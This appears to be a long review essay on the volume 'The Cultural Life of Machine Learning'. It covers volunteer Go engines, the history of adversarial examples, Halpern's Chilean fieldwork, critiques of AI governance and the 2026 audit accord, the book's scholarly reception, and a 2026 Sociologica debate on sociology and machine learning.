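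DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so volunteers built something like it. In October 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto calculated that reproducing AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, would take about 1,700 years on one consumer machine, and asked for help. Fifty-nine people contributed code to the project, LeelaZero, and many more lent computing power. By February 2021 it had played more than 21 million games against itself. Minocher presents this as players taking back power from a company, which is partly true, but the volunteers were following a method that DeepMind had published, and the views on an English-language forum may not represent those of players in Korea or China.

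The best evidence for a relational view comes from an experiment that Minocher cites. Shin and colleagues studied 1.3 million moves by professional Go players in South Korea, some of whom were doing military service and had no access to Go programs. Decisions improved among players who could use open programs and examine the programs' reasoning, but not among the others, so watching AlphaGo win had not been enough. The machine's effect on human play depended on what people could do with it, even if its own strength did not.

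### An enemy in the data

In 2023 researchers found that an opponent could beat the top Go programs with moves that a human amateur would have answered correctly. These moves resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them.

In the seventh chapter, *Adversariality in Machine Learning Systems*, Théo Lepage-Richer makes such contests central to the history of neural networks. Lepage-Richer argues that the idea of knowledge as something won by overcoming an assumed adversary runs through this history, which is usually told as steady progress from a model of the mind to a useful tool. The chapter traces the idea from Warren McCulloch, who proposed the first mathematical neurons with Walter Pitts in 1943, and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, to the recent literature on adversarial examples.

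There is something to this. Wiener spent part of the Second World War trying to predict the path of an enemy pilot, and engineers now train models against an imaginary opponent. They look for weights *w* that keep the loss *L* low even when the opponent makes the worst permitted change δ to an input *x*:

min over *w* of max over δ of *L*(*w*, *x* + δ)

But a similarity in form does not show that one idea came from the other. Aleksander Madry and colleagues, who made this formula standard in 2017, traced it to Abraham Wald, the statistician whose game against Nature had supplied Chow's loss function. That lineage runs through statistics and optimisation and does not depend on cybernetics. Wiener also distinguished a devil that deceives on purpose from one that is only disorder, and thought that scientists face the second. McCulloch and Pitts found a limit to knowledge that involves no enemy.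 If a neuron fires when either of two inputs is active, you cannot tell from its firing which one it was.

Many people who study adversarial examples have no attacker in mind either. Buckner (2020) discusses them because sceptics doubt that deep learning counts as scientific progress if humans cannot understand it. Lepage-Richer has identified a resemblance worth noticing, and there may be continuity in places, such as where the same military agencies paid for the work. A historian would have to trace the idea through teachers, citations and grants to establish continuity across seventy years.

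### The desert as a test site

Rosenblatt's perceptron, the neural network he introduced in 1958, has a better documented ancestor in the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *Planetary Intelligence*, the book's eighth chapter, Halpern (2020) notes that Rosenblatt praised Hayek for describing a nervous system without hierarchy. Hayek thought of markets in much the same way. Halpern connects this with Chile, where the Pinochet dictatorship tried out free-market policies in the 1970s, and asks how people came to believe that human survival depends on putting computers into everything. She calls this belief the "smartness mandate".

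Her material comes from a visit in March 2017. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes on a plateau 5,050 metres up in the Atacama Desert, helped produce the first image of a black hole, released in April 2019. Astronomers combined signals from observatories around the world, which together acted as a single dish the size of the Earth. Teams in Santiago used unsupervised learning to remove faults from ALMA's data, which was difficult because nobody had ever seen what the teams were looking for.

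A few miles away, the company SQM pumps brine into pools and lets the sun evaporate it for almost a year to obtain lithium for batteries. Its technical manager told Halpern that the process used almost no chemicals, but it uses water in the driest desert on Earth and threatens indigenous communities and the springs that flamingos depend on. The manager answered that new techniques would "optimize" the problem.

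Halpern's last stop was the Centre for Mathematical Modeling at the University of Chile, where researchers apply machine learning to mining. They hope to find smaller deposits, manage supply chains and recover metal from old waste. One of the centre's managers expected feedback from billions of sensors to replace the mine's hierarchies, and also wanted to rethink unions. Halpern argues that optimisation on this scale turns every limit into a threshold that somebody can push back further, which makes it hard to imagine resources running out. She also sees hope in models trained on data from whole populations. They learn from experience that no single person has had, which might remind people how much they depend on one another.

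Halpern says her account is not "a thorough or complete ethnography", and the link she draws between telescope, brine and mathematics is mostly allegory. Her claim that AI and big data raised Chile's share of the world's industrial copper from 16% in the 1990s to 30% is doubtful. Most of that rise came in the 1990s, when huge new mines such as Escondida opened, and the agreement she cites between the state copper company and an AI firm dates from 2019.

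Optimisation can also make a limit explicit. A planner can tell the program to minimise cost while using no more than a fixed amount of water, and the calculation will then show how much that limit adds to the cost. But someone has to set the limit, and the company has little reason to set a strict one. Storey (2025) discusses the broader worry that treating the planet as a programmable machine makes environmental problems look solvable by computation and plays down whatever in nature the data does not capture.

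### What governance can and cannot do

At the lithium pools, Halpern asked about who loses water but got a technical answer. In *Critical Perspectives on Governance Mechanisms for AI/ML Systems*, Stark, Greene and Hoffmann (2020) find the same substitution throughout AI governance. Their chapter, the book's ninth and last, reviews the main North American and European proposals up to early 2020.

| Mechanism | What it can achieve | What it leaves out, according to Stark and colleagues |
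|---|---|---|
| Technical tools for fairness and transparency | Detect and reduce measurable bias, and show where data came from | Social causes of harm, and disputes over what "fair" means |
| Statements of values | Give companies and governments a common ethical vocabulary | Democratic control, and the option of not building a system |
| National strategies | Fund and coordinate research | Binding rules, in most cases |
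| Local laws and bans | Stop police and other public bodies from using facial recognition | Most private uses, schools, and analysis of gait or emotion |
| Algorithmic impact assessments | Make an institution examine risks before it uses a system | Protection against political pressure to weaken them |
| Technical standards and certification | Make products consistent and compatible | Limits that conflict with the industry's growth |
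| Human rights frameworks | Offer a language that people know worldwide | Enforcement against companies, and economic equality |
| Security policy | Address military uses and espionage | A say for anyone outside a small group of experts |

In 2017 New York City set up a promising task force on the automated systems that its agencies used. Two years later the task force recommended a new city officer for algorithms but few other specific policies, and the AI Now Institute published a "shadow report" calling for much broader assessments. Stark and colleagues attribute such weak results less to technical difficulty than to pressure from people who benefit from the systems.

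Stark and colleagues fear co-optation because these mechanisms work together. A company that has adopted principles can argue that regulation is premature, and a standards committee can define good practice before legislators take an interest. In both cases experts discuss how to design a system well, and hardly anyone asks whether it should exist. The experts also gain professional status. Stark and colleagues mention the Vatican's February 2020 call for AI ethics, which IBM and Microsoft signed, and Salesforce, which bases its AI policy on human rights. In their view, a text that a company can sign without changing its business probably requires too little.

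The suspicion is reasonable, but if a company's resistance shows its power and its agreement shows co-optation, no outcome could count in a reform's favour. The chapter also contains evidence against its own thesis. Stark and colleagues call local bans on facial recognition a welcome first step, and say that social justice groups often brought them about. They also mention that a standards group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, was drafting ratings for contexts in which nobody should use automated facial analysis, and a standard that rules out some uses does not obviously serve growth.

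They look to two movements for alternatives. Tech Won't Build It grew out of Google employees' 2018 protests against Maven, a Pentagon contract for AI in drone warfare. Its members claimed a say because they do the work, whatever their expertise. The Movement for Black Lives starts by imagining a community that no longer needs police or prisons, then works back to policies such as democratic control over which surveillance technology a city buys. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) has since proposed a taxonomy of such collective resistance.

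Worker protest and democratic control over purchasing both have limits that the chapter doesn't discuss. Protest led Google to let its Maven contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, including Palantir. Democratic control over purchasing needs an ordinance and officials to enforce it. The movements are better understood as pressure for binding law than as a substitute for it.

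### The accord of 2026 and the law

The voluntary measures of late 2026 look much like those that Stark and colleagues distrusted. On 29 September, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX then agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

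The order of those dates is a problem because auditors may arrive before anyone has settled what they should check. Each company also hires its own auditor, who then has a reason to stay on good terms with it. And an audit of a company's controls doesn't give the people affected by its systems a say in whether the company should deploy them.

The accord still has a good case. Its first deadline came about three months after signature, whereas legislation often takes years. Its commitments are also more definite than the statements that Stark and colleagues criticised. In January a reporter will be able to ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor, whereas "be transparent" can mean almost anything. Auditors can read internal records that no protester or city council will see. Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law. Many American companies hired financial auditors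 before Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s, although it took the crash of 1929 to make Congress act. The accord would become co-optation in the chapter's sense if companies used it to argue that Congress need not legislate.

Binding rules have since gone further than the chapter's tone suggests. In 2020 Stark and colleagues cited critics who complained that the European Commission wanted to regulate facial recognition rather than ban it, and they regretted that local laws did not cover emotion analysis. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet or security camera footage. Police may still use live facial recognition in public in some circumstances, so the critics were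 partly right. In California, a law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, which gives tech workers some of the standing to object that the 2018 protesters had to claim for themselves.

The chapter's warning about security has held up better. Stark and colleagues borrow the term "securitization" to describe how officials present a technology as a threat to the nation and so take decisions about it out of ordinary politics. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The US government made that rule compulsory but left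 safety teams and auditors at the most powerful American laboratories to a voluntary accord.

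## How scholars received the book and what became of its field

Researchers have mentioned the book more often than discussed it. No review seems to have appeared in the main journals of sociology, media studies, science and technology studies or the history of computing. The only stand-alone review that is easy to find, Tyler Shoemaker's *Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data*, came out in a special issue of *American Literature* in June 2023, two and a half years after the book.

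Shoemaker had a tie to one of the issue's two editors, Rita Raley, who is a professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara. *Tyler Shoemaker*, a contributor page at the Los Angeles Review of Books, lists Shoemaker as a graduate student in the same department. Orit Halpern and Luke Stark, who have chapters in the book, also wrote for the issue. These ties don't make the review unfair, but the review is weak evidence of what sociologists, the readers Roberge and Castelle most wanted, thought of the book.

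Altmetric, a company that tracks online attention to research, gives an undated count of 49 readers for *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*. Thirteen were in the social sciences, five in the arts and humanities and four in computer science, while 20 gave no discipline. Nineteen were students and three were researchers. The count leaves out anyone who only borrowed the book from a library. Still, four readers in computer science is not many for a book intended to join technical and social analysis.

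### What Shoemaker took from the editors

Shoemaker begins with the many calls to make AI fair, accountable and transparent. Acting on them often means tracing downstream effects to their upstream causes. Shoemaker writes that Roberge and Castelle think this kind of explanation leaves out the decisions that went into making the system, and so tends to uphold a "positivist project" in which AI's harms ultimately need technical solutions.

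Shoemaker takes the phrase from page 12 of the editors' introduction, where they use it in discussing explainable AI, and joins it to another, "sociotechnical genesis", from page 3. There is some reason to combine them. An engineer who asks which inputs led a bank's model to refuse a loan and an auditor who asks which photographs led a classifier to misread a face are both looking for a cause that somebody could fix.

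But the engineer searches inside the model, while the auditor may go on to find a procurement contract, a deadline or a badly paid labeller, none of which retraining will fix. The remedy need not be technical either. Campaigners used the error rates that Buolamwini and Gebru had measured to argue for bans on facial recognition as well as for better classifiers. Shoemaker's version of the editors' complaint is more sweeping and easier to refute than the one they wrote.

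### Two names for one field

In their introduction to the same issue of *Critical AI*, Raley and Rhee (2023) take the book's use of "machine learning" in its main title and "AI" in its subtitle as a sign that the terms have different associations and even different scholarly communities. They mention a popular meme in which statistics gets no attention when it is called machine learning and a huge audience when it is called AI. They observe that academic work using the less glamorous name tends to go into more technical detail, and they quote the editors' description of a model as "a relatively inert, sequential, and/or recurrent structure of matrices and vectors".

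A title is weak evidence for two communities, and comparing the research programmes is more interesting. Raley and Rhee end with five lines of inquiry, several of which match the editors' own, including the history of AI, the kind of knowledge it produces, and the link between interpretability and hermeneutics. On the last, they cite Florian Cramer and M. Beatrice Fazi, not Roberge and Castelle. Either the editors' argument was already circulating among scholars or it did not spread widely.

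Raley and Rhee depart from the book in wanting critics to learn by making things. Their main example is the artist Anna Ridler, who photographed thousands of tulips over three months in the Netherlands and labelled each one by hand, with notes like "some stripes" or "dead". She then used the pictures to train a pair of networks, one that generates images of tulips and one that tries to tell those images from the photographs. Raley and Rhee think the two works, the labelled photographs and the generated tulips, together expose the "end-to-end apparatus" of AI, from labelling to processors to output. They do not credit the book for the phrase, which engineers used first. Ridler's choices are visible because one person made them all, which also limits the example. A company's dataset may involve thousands of labellers who never meet, and labelling tulips at home does not show how such a workforce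 settles its disagreements.

By 2023 the field had an institutional base. Raley and Rhee list research centres or groups at New York University, Simon Fraser, Cambridge, Karlsruhe and Rutgers, and special issues or clusters of essays in seven publications. They explain the growth mainly by timing. In the pandemic years scholars could meet online, and they had new language and image models to experiment with. If that explanation is right, the editors were early, and the field would probably have formed without them.

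### Roberge and the study of publicity

McKelvey, Redden and colleagues (2024), in *(Un)Stable Diffusions*, list the book as one of four works on critical AI studies but do not discuss its arguments. The listing is not independent recognition, because Roberge is one of the paper's four authors and two others, Fenwick McKelvey and Luke Stark, wrote chapters for the 2021 volume.

The essay is more useful as a guide to what Roberge did next. It introduces a special issue on generative AI (systems that produce text and images) and argues that these systems depend on the public in two ways. Companies train them on data that people have put online, and the attention the systems attract helps raise money for computing power. This comes close to the "back again" in the editors' end-to-end proposal, because a system's reception in society affects what its makers can afford to build. The essay also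 identifies money as the mechanism behind that loop, whereas the analogy with neural networks offered no mechanism.

McKelvey and colleagues sort public discussion of AI into four frames: hype, scandal, inevitability and silence, which covers whatever seems too settled to report. They also look at how companies use demonstrations to gain public support, and how others can use the same tactic against them. In late November 2024, a group of testers posted a link to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, to protest what they called "corporate artwashing". The link soon stopped working. The testers had released no code or documents, so the protest was almost entirely publicity.

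The word "hype" is the weak point, because it implies that a claim goes beyond the facts, and a study of press coverage cannot establish the facts about a model. The same problem applies to "criti-hype", a term McKelvey and colleagues borrow from Lee Vinsel for criticism that relies on inflated claims. They apply it to the doomsday warnings that followed the 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI experiments. Whether those warnings were inflated depends on what the systems can do, or soon will, which an end-to-end sociologist would have to check.

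Roberge has also written with Nicholas Chartier-Edwards and Etienne Grenier on "vectorial politics", the idea that machine learning's way of knowing is moving into political theory. A reviewer, in *the algorithmic condition and its limits* in CEU Review of Books, counts their chapter among the strongest in a recent collection. They start from the technique and move to its politics, with less about how people built it.

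### Critical machine learning studies

Some scholars thought that the new field paid too little attention to the machines themselves. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, Offert and Raley complain that critical AI mostly interprets "artificial intelligence" as a media discourse, when it should interpret the models and techniques. They led a working group on the subject at the University of California. Their criticism would apply to much of the 2024 essay on publicity, although its focus on publicity was deliberate.

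Their own approach starts from the fact that a model's behaviour changes with its size and training, so a finding about one version may be false of the next. They therefore want critics to study particular models at particular times and present the results as "snapshots". One of their examples is an image classifier that fails to find a cow on a beach because its training pictures showed cows in green pastures and it had learned to look for the pasture. Someone who knows about this kind of shortcut can ask specifically what a hiring or policing system uses in place of the thing it is supposed to detect.

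They teach the same way. Students read a 2018 paper that claimed to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces, and list its assumptions about sexuality and about the software. Anyone who follows the argument can see many of the flaws, and much of the difficulty turns out to be jargon. Another class discusses make-up designed to defeat facial recognition, though the make-up works only against a narrow range of models.

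The programme has not settled whether to study architectures or specific models. An architecture is a general design that many models share, and a model is one trained instance of it. In its statement, UCHRI's *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, the working group promises to attend to biases that are "architecture-specific rather than model-specific". Offert and Raley ask for analyses of specific models. Findings about an architecture last longer, but the cow on the beach depends partly on which photographs somebody collected, so a study of the design alone would not reveal it.

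Roberge and Castelle, who also worried about studies going out of date, hoped for analyses that generalise, while Offert and Raley accept that findings expire and would put a date on them. Evidence since 2021 supports dating claims about what machines can do. If the editors had limited their claim about situated meaning to the models of 2020, the television-comedy tests of 2026 would not have called it into question. The historical chapters are less likely to become outdated because they cover past events, such as Selfridge and Dinneen's work in 1955.

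### The missing laboratory

The organisers of the 2018 workshop wanted to know how particular people make machine learning in particular laboratories. Palgrave advertised *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* as an "empirically-based discussion", which is fair, since archives and published papers should count as empirical sources. But no contributor spent months watching engineers at work. Halpern came closest, with one trip to three sites in Chile.

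The sociologist Florian Jaton had already published research from inside a Swiss computer science laboratory in 2017, so lack of access doesn't explain the gap. Jaton studied "ground truths", the collections of labelled examples that define the correct answers for an algorithm, and showed how much of an algorithm's eventual behaviour its designers settle when they assemble them.

Isak Engdahl, whose Lund dissertation is about computer vision, has since done a similar study of a much larger project. Engdahl's 2024 article reports an ethnography of a group from industry and universities that was building a benchmark, a shared dataset for other researchers to train and compare their systems on. The dataset consisted of recordings of people's everyday activities. The group had written standards for what to record and how to label it, but the standards worked only because members kept negotiating,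 reassuring and adjusting. Some of this work affected the recording itself, so Engdahl doubts the usual description of such data as unscripted life "in the wild".

Roberge and Castelle accused other researchers of neglecting this stage, and the finding qualifies their account of the field's pragmatism. In Engdahl's case, people had to agree on what there was to predict before they could be pragmatic about predicting it. But this is a single project, and a group building a benchmark for strangers probably has to spell out more than a team training a model for its own use.

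The 2025 field guide for ethnographers is designed differently and gives no comparable account of a single group. The last of the four moments it lists, when the data no longer match the world, is the hardest to observe. A researcher would have to return months or years after the engineers had moved on, and funding for fieldwork seldom lasts that long. Without that visit, an ethnographer can describe how people made a system but not how its effects led to its redesign.

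### Sociology with machine learning

The data stop matching the world partly because people react to how others classify them. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this the looping effect, and Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, uses it to argue that machine learning will not turn sociology into a predictive science. Unlike the weight of a stone, a category such as race or class changes as people use it, and it also varies from place to place. The British and American censuses code ethnicity and race in fundamentally different ways, so a model trained on one country's categories applies them when used in the other.

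The essay belongs to a debate published in the journal *Sociologica* in August 2026. Marres (2026) explains in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* that the contributors were asked whether a science of society should look for general patterns, as physics does, or interpret what people mean. The debate grew out of a symposium at Warwick in June 2025 that Castelle helped to organise. Neither Marres nor Pardo-Guerra cites the 2021 book, which was about the sociology of machine learning, whereas the debate is largely about doing sociology with machine learning.

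The arguments still overlap. Pardo-Guerra draws on Jaton to list three choices behind any ground truth: how to define the problem, what data to collect, and how to label the targets. All three appear in Mendon-Plasek's account of Perspective, the tool for spotting abusive comments. An algorithm cannot correct these choices because its output is judged against them, but people can, as Perspective's developers did.

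Pardo-Guerra adds that a bigger dataset makes the problem worse, since a billion posts come from more varied and obscure circumstances than a thousand do. That is true if the researcher pools the posts, but a large collection also lets the researcher compare circumstances, for example by checking whether a word that is an insult in one forum is a greeting in another.

The essay is less convincing about novelty. Pardo-Guerra accepts that AI agents can now write a quantitative social science paper from a single prompt, but doubts that they can get beyond the patterns in their training data. An agent that analyses new data is not limited to its training data, and AlphaGo learned from human games before it played in ways that differed from them.

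Castelle's contribution is more hopeful. Auguste Comte, who founded sociology in the nineteenth century, first called it "social physics". Marres reports Castelle's point that there was a rival "science of ideas" at the time, which would have started from sensations and included the use of language and signs. Simulations with language models might return sociology to that approach, because a researcher who fills a simulated town with talking agents has to think about what talking does. In the same debate, Carrie Friese applies the older worry about co-text to sociologists' own methods. She objects that such simulations leave out bodies, feelings and places, which an interpretive sociologist has to encounter in person.

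Castelle's work has moved towards language, and Roberge's towards publicity and politics. Each has studied one part of the end-to-end process, but neither seems to have followed a single system through all of it.

Nicholas Gane and Roger Burrows, also in *Sociologica*, think the question of method is a distraction. They argue that universities adopt chatbots mainly to save money, and that researchers already depend on AI through search engines and citation databases, whether they choose to or not. Marres goes further and warns of a "hollowing out" of society, in which AI weakens the institutions that let people notice what a technology is doing to them and respond. Roberge and Castelle took for granted that a system's political impact would influence how the next one is made, and this weakening would remove that influence. Marres presents it as a danger to avert, and supports the warning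 with a working paper on possible risks, such as automated submissions that overwhelm the channels through which citizens reach their governments.
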